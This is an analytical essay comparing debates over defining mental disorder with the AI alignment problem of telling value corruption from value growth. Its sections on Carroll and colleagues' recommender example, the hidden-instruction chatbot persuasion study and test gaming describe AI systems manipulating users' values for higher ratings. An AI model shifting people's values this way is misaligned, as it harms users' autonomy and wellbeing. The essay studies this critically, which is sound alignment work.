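# Telling value corruption from value growth: what the debates over defining mental disorder offer AI alignment

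## The problem, and why psychiatry has faced a similar one

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge options, such as honesty or animal welfare. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as lentils over steak. Both change over a lifetime. When a teenager who cared mainly about popularity comes to care about fairness, most onlookers see healthy development, or value growth. When a recruit to a violent sect learns to despise everyone outside it, they see value corruption. This is damage to the person or to their capacity to value things, and it may be real even if the person now approves of the result.

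Telling value corruption from value growth has become a practical problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to what people want and value. Assistants advise people on hard decisions, recommender systems choose what people watch and read, and both adjust to how people respond. Psychiatrists and philosophers of medicine have argued for decades over a similar distinction, between mental disorder and states of mind that are merely unusual, unhappy or unwelcome to others. They have proposed many tests and documented what went wrong with them.

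### Which values should a system serve?

A designer who wants a system to serve its user's values has to decide whether to serve the values the user has now or those the user will have later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through the options with simplified examples. In one, a system chooses at each step between showing conspiracy material to a user named Bob and doing nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates a step with conspiracy material at −100 and a step without it at +10. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step with the material at +100 and a step without it at −100.

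Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Over two steps, showing him the material yields −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so with three or more steps the best policy by this measure is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system doesn't have to be programmed to mislead him, because this policy wins simply by creating a Bob who gives higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn over time from clicks maximise roughly this kind of sum.

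One fix is to rate everything by the values Bob had at the start, which protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will work to keep him one and to reverse any change in his views that leads him away from that. The same paper describes a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot optimises for his initial judgements, it will encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later.

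*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the more general point that an AI that anchors people to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which they would grow. It suggests that the system rapidly update its picture of the user's values, which may partly prevent this. But rapid updating moves the system back towards the first design, in which whatever the user comes to value becomes the new target, regardless of how they came to value it.

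A system also cannot find the answer in the ratings alone. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired, but when energised she approves of them, even for times when she is tired. Her ratings are identical to Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana (though some would call that paternalistic) and leave Bob alone, but no formula based only on the ratings can produce both results. A test for value change is an attempt to identify what else distinguishes the two cases.

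### The value change problem

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, made an early call for a research field on how AI systems change what people want. They distinguished preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation, and pointed out that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. A year later, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays, argued from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and some are not, and AI systems can affect how they change and will become more able to. It concluded that alignment must ensure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

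*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that values are malleable. A person may replace a value, add a new one, or refine an existing one, as when someone who took honesty to mean not telling lies comes to think it also rules out misleading silences. The main argument is that nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations on which they have no evaluative stance, and forming one changes their values. The later value was not already there in latent form. For example, nothing in a child who hates violence determines whether they will become a pacifist or a defender of a strong state that keeps the peace.

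A harder objection to answer is that only shallow values change, as means to deeper ones that stay fixed. On this view, someone who learns to love poetry has only found a new route to pleasure. Ammann replies in part that deeper values can change less easily than shallow ones and still be malleable. Even if some core were wholly fixed, the practical problem would remain, because a system would still need to know whether a new enthusiasm served that core or had begun to work against it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also treat the difference as one of degree. They sort what people want into four layers, from momentary urges through goals and identity to abstract values, and cite research on change at every layer. For the most abstract layer, that research mostly describes slow shifts between generations.

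The second premise concerns how a person's values change, not whether the new values are good. It is restricted in this way because the person's old and new values may support opposite judgments of the change, and neither set is obviously a neutral standard. The essays provisionally treat self-determination as a mark of a legitimate process. But a person can freely reason their way into cruelty, so it remains an open question whether process is all that matters.

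There is now experimental evidence for the third premise. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the persuasive chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency. Both shifts were still present two weeks later, and participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

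The study is small, and its chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but the neutral conversations are a weak check on it because ratings for those scenarios began near the middle. Judging one scenario differently is also not the same as changing a value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured value priorities directly, and found that people shifted theirs towards personal concerns after talking with a language model that didn't mention values or argue for anything. That shift had receded by the next task. So a short conversation can change people's judgements or value priorities, sometimes without anyone intending it, but the evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed, and neither experiment covers years of daily use.

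In 2018, AI safety researchers were already debating a related worry, that a system that sincerely tries to do what its user wants could still corrupt that user's values. It might give people power, or put them in novel situations, faster than their moral development could keep up. It might invent pleasures that they could not resist. It might respond to a moral question with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Good intentions do not prevent this, because human judgement is fallible, and a system that searches hard enough for things a person will approve of will find some that the person approves of by mistake.

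Some people in that debate thought the problem mattered much less than making AI systems well motivated, since a well-motivated system could help people understand their values before it did anything irreversible. Others asked how a person's values could be mistaken when values are themselves the standard. One answer is that people have wishes about how their values should develop, and an AI system can follow those wishes. But this answer is complete only if nobody can be wrong about what they ought to value, and philosophers have not settled whether that is true.

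A test for value change can make two kinds of error. The first, blocking growth, is flagging healthy development as damage, so that a system relying on the test resists the development or tries to undo it. The second, passing corruption, is clearing a change that damages the person, so that the system keeps causing such changes or takes its instructions from the damaged values. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, since a system can treat every change as suspect to avoid passing corruption, or accept every change to avoid blocking growth.

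Researchers have had to distinguish value corruption from value growth without an agreed test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, includes a rubric under which a changed view counts as genuine moral learning if the user has reflected on it, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents their values. A devoted cult member might report that feeling too. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues against relying on values fixed in advance, acknowledges that it cannot say how healthy value development differs from drift or manipulation.

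### What a definition of mental disorder is for

A mental disorder is a condition of mind or behaviour that counts as a medical problem, but what makes it count is disputed. The best-known definition is in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In daily practice, clinicians use the criteria for particular diagnoses, and the general definition matters most when someone asks whether a diagnosis belongs in the manual. The answer has practical consequences because insurers pay for the treatment of disorders, researchers recruit patients by diagnosis, and courts may excuse or confine people based partly on a diagnosis.

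A definition of mental disorder also has to exclude people who are not ill. Grief is painful and eccentricity can be alarming, but neither is an illness merely for that reason. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with schizophrenia, and the DSM listed homosexuality as a disorder until the 1970s. If a definition has no criterion beyond disapproval, psychiatrists can diagnose people merely for living in ways that others dislike.

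This resembles the difficulty with value change, because in both fields the person's own judgment is important evidence but can't always settle the matter. A woman with anorexia may defend her pursuit of thinness as what she truly cares about. A gay man in 1965, when the diagnostic manual classed homosexuality as a disorder, could have defended his way of living in much the same words. So a clinician can't always defer to the patient, which would fail the woman, or to the manual, which would have failed the man. Psychiatry, too, can err in either direction, by treating a difference as an illness or by leaving an illness untreated because the patient sees nothing wrong.

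The proposed remedies are also similar. Some theorists define disorder by a failure inside the person and others by harm, while Jerome Wakefield's definition requires both. Clinicians ask whether patients experience a condition as part of themselves or as something alien. They also assess decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Kanwal and Tran touch on this connection, noting that capacity-based accounts of informed consent separate autonomous preferences from those that arise under coercion or pathology.

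The comparison is limited because most bad values are not illnesses. Greed and contempt for outsiders are common in mentally healthy people, and psychiatrists have good reason not to diagnose these traits as disorders, since a profession that treats bad values as symptoms can soon treat dissent as a symptom too. Propaganda that teaches someone to hate may corrupt their values without causing a disorder. If developers used a test for disorder unchanged, it would miss much of the corruption that worries alignment researchers.

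A diagnosis also usually concerns a patient's present condition rather than a change in it. The patient may have had the condition since childhood, with no healthier earlier self for comparison. A judgement of growth or corruption compares a person's values before and after a change. For an AI system, it often also requires an estimate of how the person's values would have developed without the system, which a psychiatrist usually doesn't need to make a diagnosis. Carroll and colleagues use such a baseline when they define influence as a departure from how the person's evaluations would have evolved if the system had done nothing.

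### Six cases and four questions

Six cases make the tests easier to compare. Daniel and Elsa are characters from the essays on the value change problem, Bob is the user in the conspiracy example, and the other three cases come from medicine.

- Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, and after weeks of attentive listening he comes to love it.
- Elsa comes to love jazz in a cult that venerates it and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members.
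- The medicated gambler is a Parkinson's patient who starts to crave gambling after going on a drug for the disease.
- The woman with anorexia values thinness above her own life.
- The gay man in 1965 stops wishing to be straight, against the medical opinion of his day.
- Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist because a recommender system shows him conspiracy material.

Daniel and Elsa end with the same value, so a test that looks only at what people value cannot tell them apart. The woman with anorexia and the gay man both endorse something that the medicine of their time calls pathological, which is a problem for any test that relies only on the person's approval or only on expert opinion. The gambler's change came from a side effect, with no manipulator involved. Most readers today will probably see growth in Daniel and the gay man and corruption in the rest. A test that gives a different result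 needs a justification, but it is not automatically wrong, because confident judgments can be mistaken, as those of many psychiatrists about the gay man would have been in 1965.

Four questions apply to every test:

1. What must an observer know in order to apply it? A chat assistant has the user's words and perhaps a history of earlier conversations. It has no brain scan, and it often has no record of what the user does next.
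2. Does it presuppose which values are good? If so, it can carry the prejudices of its authors, as the DSM did in 1965. If not, it may have no objection to a terrible value that someone has acquired freely.
3. How does it judge the six cases?
4. Can a system that profits from the change game it?

Psychiatry offers less help with the last question, because clinicians do not normally produce the conditions they diagnose. Bob's recommender system produces the change in him, gets higher ratings as a result, and holds much of the evidence about how it happened. If the test is whether Bob approves of his new outlook, training the system to pass it rewards the system for whatever secures his approval. The conspiracy material can itself secure that approval, because it changes Bob's judgment of his outlook along with the outlook.

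## Dysfunction: has something in the person stopped working?

A doctor who tells a patient that her thyroid gland has failed is making a claim about the gland, which a blood test can support or refute, and not a judgement about how she lives. If value corruption were similar, an observer could distinguish it from growth without first deciding which values are good. Corruption would be a change in values caused by the failure of some mechanism in the person, and growth would be a change produced by mechanisms in working order. This criterion would also give dissidents and minorities some protection, because people who disapproved of their values could not call them corrupt without finding a failed mechanism.

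It is hard to say in factual terms what it means for a part of a person to fail. Christopher Boorse compares the part with the same part in similar people, while Jerome Wakefield judges it by what natural selection shaped it to do.

### Boorse's statistical account

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, compares a patient with a reference class of people of the same sex and roughly the same age, such as girls between seven and nine. The normal function of a body part is whatever that part typically contributes, within the class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood. The thumping noise it makes isn't a function, because it doesn't help keep anyone alive. A person is healthy if each part is ready to perform all its normal functions with at least typical efficiency when needed. A disease is an internal state that reduces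 one or more of these abilities below that level.

The account needs a cut-off, because efficiency usually varies by degrees. Boorse accepts that it can only be set by convention, but thinks the exact line rarely matters, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Only low efficiency counts, so a distance runner's exceptional heart is healthy.

On this view, calling a condition a disease does not imply that it is bad or that it should be treated. Being short may make someone's life worse than a mild allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. Cowpox is a disease even when catching it protects someone from smallpox. Doctors prescribe contraceptives without considering fertility an illness. Boorse limited the 1977 article to bodily medicine because psychological uses of the word "health" are so controversial, but applied the account to mental health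 elsewhere.

Conditions that nearly everyone has are a problem for a statistical definition of disease. If polluted air irritates everyone's lungs, irritated lungs are typical and so don't count as a disease. Boorse therefore favours adding a clause under which a limit on an ability also counts as a disease if something in the environment causes it, however common it is.

A similar problem would arise with values, because an AI system can influence a whole population at once. If a recommender system made most people more suspicious of one another, suspicion would become typical, and none of them would count as dysfunctional compared with the average. Boorse's extra clause could reverse that result, but only if an observer already knew which ability the system had impaired and how well that ability would have worked otherwise.

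### How the comparison group changes the verdict

Whether someone's bone density counts as too low depends heavily on the reference class. Under the World Health Organization's definition, an older woman has osteoporosis if her bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for young women. (The standard deviation measures how widely a group's values spread around their mean.) Doctors also judge older men by the figures for young women (Binney 2022, *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*). The numbers below are invented but roughly realistic, with densities in grams per square centimetre.

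| Patient | Comparison group | Group mean | Standard deviation | Patient's distance from mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 75, density 0.54 | Young women | 0.85 | 0.12 | −2.58 | Osteoporosis |
| Woman of 75, density 0.54 | Women of her age | 0.65 | 0.11 | −1.00 | No osteoporosis |
| Man of 75, density 0.57 | Young men | 0.93 | 0.14 | −2.57 | Osteoporosis |
| Man of 75, density 0.57 | Young women | 0.85 | 0.12 | −2.33 | No osteoporosis |

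The cut-off is the same in every row, and each person's bones are the same in both of their rows. Only the comparison group differs, and changing it reverses the verdict for both the woman and the man.

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, based a general objection on this kind of dependence. If very heavy drinkers formed a reference class of their own, their damaged livers would be typical for the class, and Boorse's definition would call them healthy. Boorse therefore has to exclude that class, but he can't do so on the ground that heavy drinkers have diseased livers, because disease is what he is trying to define.

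Boorse requires a reference class to be a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design. Kingma argues that none of these terms excludes classes made up of sick people. Groups of sick people occur in nature just as groups of healthy people do. Excluding rare groups wouldn't solve this, since short sight is common and queen bees, a legitimate class, are rare. Uniformity doesn't exclude sick people either, because people with the same genetic syndrome can resemble each other closely. "Design" includes Huntington's disease if it means what is in the genes, and sickle-cell anaemia if it means what natural selection maintains.

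Kingma then imagines a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only in also grouping people by sexual orientation. Boorse's theory classifies homosexuality as a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, whereas the rival classifies a gay man as healthy because he functions as gay men typically do. No fact about the man settles which theory to use. Boorse defends classifying homosexuality as a disease, but denies that this makes it bad or gives anyone a reason to treat it.

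Kingma expected Boorse to answer that his reference classes are the ones that belong to the concept of health, and that other classes would yield other concepts. Boorse had similarly argued that choosing wood over concrete for a house is a value judgement, but that this doesn't make "wood" an evaluative word. His eventual reply, which Binney quotes, was close to the one Kingma expected. He said he was analysing a concept medicine already had, and that the rival concepts existed only in the minds of philosophers.

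The reply saves part of the theory. Once someone has chosen the classes, whether a given liver falls below the line is a factual question, and Kingma agrees. But the reply gives no reason to use Boorse's classes when deciding what to do about the gay man.

Binney's evidence also casts doubt on the claim that doctors have no such choices to make. Many rejected age-adjusted standards for bone density because high fracture risk is normal in old people and such standards would hide it. They judged men by women's figures because a man and a woman with the same measured density have about the same risk of fracture, and it seemed unreasonable to give them different diagnoses. The World Health Organization even considered setting the threshold two standard deviations above the average bone density of people who had already broken bones. Boorse acknowledged that osteoporosis was a difficulty. He suggested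 that old age might not be a proper stage of human life, in which case young adults could be the right standard for everyone older. He also saw that this would make menopause a disease. The suggestion also doesn't explain why doctors would measure men against women.

Anyone who applied a statistical test to values would have to make the same choice, without an established medical practice to guide them. Bob's conspiracy theories are unusual in the general public but may be average among heavy users of the same recommender system, much as a damaged liver is average among heavy drinkers. A monk's lack of interest in having children is unusual for a man of forty but ordinary for a monk. So the test gives a result only after someone has chosen a comparison group, and that choice can introduce the prejudice the test was supposed to keep out.

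### Wakefield's evolutionary account

Wakefield developed his definition in 1992 partly in reply to the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who had argued since 1960 that a real illness requires a lesion, or damage to bodily tissue. Doctors find no lesion in most of the people they call mentally ill, so Szasz concluded that mental illness is a myth and that these people have problems in living. Wakefield replied that Szasz had misunderstood bodily illness, because unusual tissue counts as a lesion only if it fails to do its job. Failure of function is therefore the more basic idea, and it applies to minds as well, since a person's memory, perception or fear can also fail to do its job. Boorse had similarly argued that a definition based on abnormal structure would count unusually good organs as diseased.

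Peter Sedgwick, a left-wing critic of psychiatry, thought that all illness, including bodily illness, was a matter of human values. In nature, Sedgwick wrote, an old man's broken femur has no more significance than an autumn leaf snapping from its twig. Wakefield's account implies a natural difference between the two, whether or not anyone cares about it. Thigh bones have their present form partly because they supported our ancestors' bodies, and a broken one can't support a body, whereas a tree that sheds its leaves in autumn is working as natural selection shaped it to.

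*Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept* (Fagerberg, 2023) sets out the resulting definition's two conditions. An internal mechanism must be unable to perform its natural function, and this must harm the person by the standards of their culture. A natural function is an effect that helps explain, through evolution, why the mechanism exists and is structured as it is. Eyes exist because seeing helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so eyes that can't see have failed. Failure doesn't depend on what is average, so if a parasite blinded everyone in a village, every eye there would still have failed.

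Wakefield requires both conditions because either one alone would count too many things as disorders. People evolved to have two kidneys, but surgeons who take one from a healthy donor don't think they are causing a disorder, because the donor usually does well with the other. Poverty and illiteracy do great harm, but people can be poor or illiterate without having anything wrong inside them. The harm condition openly depends on social values, while the failure condition is meant to be purely factual, so a value-neutral test of value change would have to rely on the failure condition.

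### Same behaviour, different cause

Some evidence suggests that clinicians think about disorder in roughly this way. Conduct disorder is a diagnosis for young people who persistently break rules and violate the rights of others. According to the text of the DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of the manual, clinicians should make the diagnosis only if the behaviour came from a dysfunction inside the young person, not if it was a reaction to a bad environment, but the listed criteria mentioned only behaviour. *Should the DSM-IV Diagnostic Criteria for Conduct Disorder Consider Social Context?* (Wakefield, Pottick and Kirk, 2002) examined this mismatch by asking mental health professionals to judge case descriptions. A separate study by Wakefield, Kirk and colleagues, *Disorder attribution and clinical judgment in the assessment of adolescent antisocial behavior*, gave such descriptions to 250 master's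 students in social work. Every youth described met the official criteria, but the researchers varied the background to suggest either an internal dysfunction or a normal response to difficult circumstances.

In several studies of this kind, clinicians were less likely to see a mental disorder when the background suggested a normal reaction, even though the symptoms were the same. *Treating the Child or Syndrome* (2017) extended the design to treatment decisions, in a survey sent to 1,540 experienced psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. The case had nine versions, combining three backgrounds (one pointing to internal dysfunction, one pointing to the environment, and none given) with a youth who was Black, white or Hispanic. The clinicians rated how effective each of 14 treatments would be.

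These studies support Wakefield's claim about what people mean by "disorder", but they don't show that anyone can detect a dysfunction. *Considering Disruptive Behaviors*, an editorial published alongside the 2002 experiment, called the set-up contrived, partly because the case descriptions tell the reader what caused the behaviour. When a clinician meets a boy who keeps getting into fights, the clinician has to work out the cause. A chat assistant is usually in a worse position because it has only one person's account of events.

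A boy who joins a gang because his neighbourhood rewards toughness may have learned the way people normally do. A dysfunction test would rightly not diagnose him with a disorder, but it would also find nothing wrong with any contempt for outsiders that he learned there.

### Objections to the evolutionary account

Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, argue that evolution can't separate disorders from other conditions in the way Wakefield wants. One reason they give is that many human abilities are by-products of evolution. Selection probably never favoured arithmetic or music as such, and both grew out of more general abilities. Yet doctors regard acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate, as a disorder. If nothing evolved to do arithmetic, then in acalculia no mechanism has failed at what it evolved to do.

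Wakefield answers that people call such a loss a disorder because they infer damage to an underlying system that natural selection did shape. Reading is too recent for natural selection to have produced it, yet an adult who can't read after a stroke has a disorder, while one who was never taught to read does not. Lilienfeld and Marino anticipated this answer and objected that the underlying brain systems evolved for other tasks, so failing at arithmetic is not a failure at those tasks. Wakefield's argument is the stronger one when there is independent evidence of damage, as there is after a stroke. Without such evidence, the inference is hard to check.

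Widening the definition to cover by-products would create a different problem, because it could make unbelief a disorder. Lilienfeld and Marino suggest that religion is a by-product. If an unbeliever's religious capacity therefore counted as failing, and his neighbours persecuted him for his unbelief, he would have both the dysfunction and the harm that the definition requires. The psychiatrists who diagnosed Soviet dissidents could have used such a definition.

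This matters for values because Lilienfeld and Marino's list of likely by-products includes religion, politics, music and art, which are among the things people care about most and change their minds about most often. Natural selection set no correct level of enthusiasm for a by-product such as music.

Lilienfeld and Marino also argue that the boundary of disorder is unclear. Natural selection leaves a wide range of normal fear and grief, and the best response for one person depends on that person's other traits. Wakefield had said that post-traumatic stress disorder is a dysfunction partly because the reaction can persist for months or years after the danger has gone. Lilienfeld and Marino ask how many months are too many, and say that biology doesn't set a cutoff. They conclude that "disorder" is a Roschian concept (after the psychologist Eleanor Rosch), a category with clear examples at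 its centre, blurred edges and no defining features. Wakefield replies that a blurred boundary can still separate different things, as dusk separates day from night. That seems right, but the people who most need a test of value change are dealing with borderline cases.

Lilienfeld and Marino also point out that some recognised disorders look like evolved defences working normally. Vomiting expels poison, and a panic attack is a normal alarm that goes off at the wrong moment. Wakefield can answer that the disorder is the poisoning, or the fault that sets off the alarm without a threat. This answer is weaker where the environment has changed but the mechanism hasn't. People with a phobia of blood may faint because a drop in blood pressure once reduced bleeding from wounds. Bandages have made this response much less useful, so the phobia may come from a fear system that still works much as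 it originally did. Wakefield accepts that a mismatch between an evolved mechanism and modern life is not, on its own, a dysfunction.

This may be the most important concession in the debate for an AI system. Human curiosity didn't evolve to cope with a feed that is continually adjusted to show people what they can't resist. If the feed leads someone into an obsession, every mechanism involved may be working normally.

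A remaining problem is that biologists can't say with confidence what things such as sadness and dreaming are for, so it's unclear how a clinician could tell that they have failed. Wakefield's reply, which Fagerberg reconstructs, is called black box essentialism. On this view, people start from clear examples of functions, such as sight, and use "function" for whatever shares their underlying nature, even if they don't know what that nature is. Long before Darwin, doctors could tell that a blind eye had failed. Scientists later discovered that natural selection was what made sight a function of the eye.

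Fagerberg separates a modest claim from a risky one. The modest claim is that people call a condition a disorder when they believe that something has gone wrong inside a person and that this is bad. She finds this hard to deny, but also hard to refute, since Wakefield can explain an apparent counterexample by saying the speaker must believe there is a dysfunction. The risky claim is that going wrong always means failing to perform an evolved function. An AI system couldn't do much with the modest claim, which leaves "going wrong" undefined. The risky claim defines it, but little is known about the evolved functions involved in values.

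### Values that don't help people reproduce

The simplest way to apply all this to values is to judge them by whether they help a person survive and have children. This test gives terrible results, because it makes a nun's celibacy look like a defect, along with decisions to adopt, to donate a kidney to a stranger or to go to prison for a principle. It also implies that a man who comes to care about people on the other side of the world has started to malfunction.

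Neither Boorse nor Wakefield has to judge values this way, because both assign functions to the parts of a person. A mechanism can do what it evolved to do and still produce a value that leaves the person without descendants. The nun may have learned from people she admired and thought hard about what they taught her, without anything in her having failed. A more plausible test is therefore whether the new value resulted from a breakdown in one of the mechanisms through which people form and revise their values, including memory, learning from reward, sympathy and the ability to restrain an impulse.

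### The medicated gambler

This version of the test works well in one case. Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate it. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) explains that dopamine treatment acts on the brain's reward pathways, which play a role in addiction, as well as on those that control movement.

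Doctors first reported compulsive gambling in connection with this treatment in 2000, according to the review *The role of dopamine in risk taking*. The review puts the rate among people with Parkinson's at 1.7% to 6.1%, compared with a lifetime rate of about 0.9% to 2.5% in the general public. The finding surprised researchers because people with the disease have a reputation for being cautious, punctual and uninterested in novelty.

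Gambling is one of several impulse control disorders that these drugs can bring on, along with compulsive shopping, hypersexuality and binge eating. The German neurologists' guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a survey of more than 3,000 patients, of whom 14% had at least one such disorder, and a French study in which 46% of patients on dopamine agonists developed one within five years. The first figure is a snapshot, while the second counts new cases over time. Even snapshots vary widely, from 2.6% to 34.8% in the studies Martins and colleagues reviewed.

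Parkinson's disease itself can't be the whole explanation. Doctors also prescribe dopamine agonists for prolactinoma, a benign tumour of the pituitary gland, and *Treatment of Prolactinoma* reports impulse control disorders in 8% to 25% of those patients. Reducing the dose usually helps people who developed Parkinson's early, according to *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*. *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil* (Wang, Lu and Xun, 2021) describes a 28-year-old woman who began gambling compulsively while taking piribedil, a dopamine agonist. Her doctors withdrew the drug and treated her depression.

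So a known cause acts on a mechanism with a fairly clear function, and the craving often weakens when the cause does. Someone can judge this to be a dysfunction without disapproving of gambling. It is also one of the few judgments in this area that a chat assistant could easily help with. If a user mentions a sudden passion for betting, the assistant can ask whether he has started a new medicine and suggest that he talk to his doctor.

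The answer wouldn't settle the matter, though. Rates of gambling are only about twice as high in patients as in the public, so some patients who gamble would probably have done so anyway, and the observer also needs to know when the gambling began. It is also unclear how often patients' values have changed at all. The German guideline describes gambling that patients can't control, and a man may hate his betting but be unable to stop, in which case his ability to act on his values has failed but the values themselves may be intact.

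*Treatment of Prolactinoma* also includes preoccupation with hobbies among the impulse control disorders. If Daniel had been taking a dopamine agonist during his weeks of attentive listening, his love of jazz could have arisen in much the same way as the gambler's craving. Some people would say the drug had benefited him. The evidence of dysfunction would be the same for Daniel and the gambler, and only a judgement about whether the result was good or bad could separate the two cases.

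### What is valuing for?

The gambler is an easy case because the drug disturbs a part of the brain whose function is fairly clear. Applying the test more widely requires an account of what valuing as a whole is supposed to achieve, and each plausible account has some flaw.

Perhaps people's capacity to form values evolved so that they could absorb their group's norms and cooperate. In that case, Elsa's capacity was working well when she converted in the cult, and the gay man's refusal to accept the opinion of his day was a malfunction. Perhaps values exist to keep a person's conduct steady over the years. Then the anorexic woman's values are working well, since few people pursue anything so consistently. Or perhaps the function of valuing is to detect what is worth caring about. That fits the six cases, but to tell whether someone's values were detecting it correctly, an observer would already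 have to know what was worth caring about, and so wouldn't need the test.

Biology might one day favour one of these answers. Lilienfeld and Marino raise a further difficulty. Selection never stops, and different periods favour different traits, so what counts as a dysfunction depends on which period sets the standard. If we use a past period, a response that serves people well today can count as a failure. Using the present instead would mean that appendicitis is not a disorder, since the appendix no longer gives anyone an advantage.

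### The cost of taking evolution as the standard

Even if biologists discovered what valuing evolved to do, it would still be unclear why anyone should want their values to do it. Philosophers have examined evolutionary debunking arguments, which cast doubt on people's values by appealing to their evolutionary origins. Darwin suggested the basic idea when he wrote that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

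Sharon Street gave the argument its best-known form in 2006, as a dilemma for people who believe that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people tend to value. If that influence had nothing to do with the truth about value, our values could come near the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive what was valuable, but there is a simpler explanation. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the caring was correct.

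If this is right, we can't treat the fact that evolution favoured a value as evidence that the value is sound, or a departure from the evolved pattern as evidence of corruption. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer went further in 2012, arguing that equal concern for everyone's good is more trustworthy than concern for oneself and one's family because selection is unlikely to have produced it. On their view, the man who comes to care about distant strangers has moved towards the truth, and a test based on reproductive fitness would mistake this change for corruption.

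Many philosophers reject these arguments. Some reply that evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which they can use to correct their evolved attitudes. Street herself concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of the people doing the valuing. The first response relies on good reasoning and the second on people's own attitudes, so neither makes fitness the standard.

Wakefield can instead reply that he never said evolved functions were good. In his definition, the failure condition only states a fact, and the harm condition supplies the evaluation. This is a sound defence of his account of disorder. But a dysfunction test for value change was attractive because it might avoid deciding which changes are bad, and applying Wakefield's harm condition requires that decision.

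### The six cases

The mechanism version of the test gives the expected result for Daniel. He paid attention, his tastes responded to what he heard, and nothing failed.

Elsa's case is harder. The cult's drugs may have impaired her judgement while she was taking them, and to that extent the test detects a problem with her conversion. But coercive persuasion can work through an ordinary desire to belong, without damaging anything. A year after she leaves, when the drugs have worn off, an examination might find that every mechanism works normally and that she still loves jazz. The observer would need to know her history to see a problem.

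The medicated gambler fails the test, as he should. The woman with anorexia probably fails it too, because hunger and the fear of death normally stop people from starving themselves but haven't stopped her. We can suspect that something has stopped working without knowing what it is, but we would need more evidence to tell whether the failure lies in her values, her appetite or how she sees her body.

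The verdict on the gay man in 1965 depends on whether the observer examines his orientation or the change in what he wanted. Boorse's account classes his orientation as a disease, and Kingma's rival theory classes it as normal. On Wakefield's account, the answer depends on whether an evolved mechanism had failed, which nobody knew in 1965. His orientation stayed the same, but he stopped wishing to be straight, and healthy people do give up wishes after living with them for years. An observer who examines that change finds no dysfunction. Many psychiatrists of the time would have examined the orientation instead, and taken his contentment as a further symptom.

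Bob passes, and this is the test's worst mistake. He noticed alarming claims, remembered them and came to trust the people who repeated them, as his ancestors would have done. The recommender system can change him without gaming the test, because it works through abilities that are functioning normally. The only dysfunction one could argue for is that his conspiracy theories lie outside the range of beliefs that human learning evolved to produce. Wakefield allows that normal learning mechanisms can generate a disorder in this way, but Lilienfeld and Marino reply that only convention determines where such a range ends.

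## Harm: is the change bad, and by whose standards?

If Bob had a sister, she probably wouldn't care whether some mechanism in him had failed. She would say that the conspiracy theories had made his life worse, and that this was enough to call the change corruption. Many philosophers of psychiatry think about disorder in a similar way. According to normativism, calling a condition a disorder is fundamentally a value judgement, so no list of facts about the person can replace it. Applied to values, the normativist test is whether the change is bad.

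Evidence of harm is often easier to find than evidence of dysfunction. A chat assistant can't examine a user's brain, but the user may mention unpaid bills, lost sleep or a friend who has stopped calling. It is harder to choose the standard by which these things count as harm.

### Why normativists think values are unavoidable

Peter Sedgwick argued that nature contains no diseases, only events that people mind. An old man's broken femur, he said, has no more significance in nature than a fallen autumn leaf. He also used the example of potato blight. If farmers wanted to grow the parasite and had no use for potatoes, they would see the potatoes as its food and wouldn't speak of a blight, though the biology would be the same.

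Boorse (1975), in *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, replies that biologists study the diseases of fruit flies and sharks without assuming that healthy flies or sharks are good for us. He adds that it makes little sense to talk about a begonia's best interests, and he thinks normativists have to treat a begonia's disease as a figure of speech, like a wolf's courage. A normativist could answer that biologists have adopted the organism's survival as their standard, but would then be conceding that people can apply a standard of health without endorsing it.

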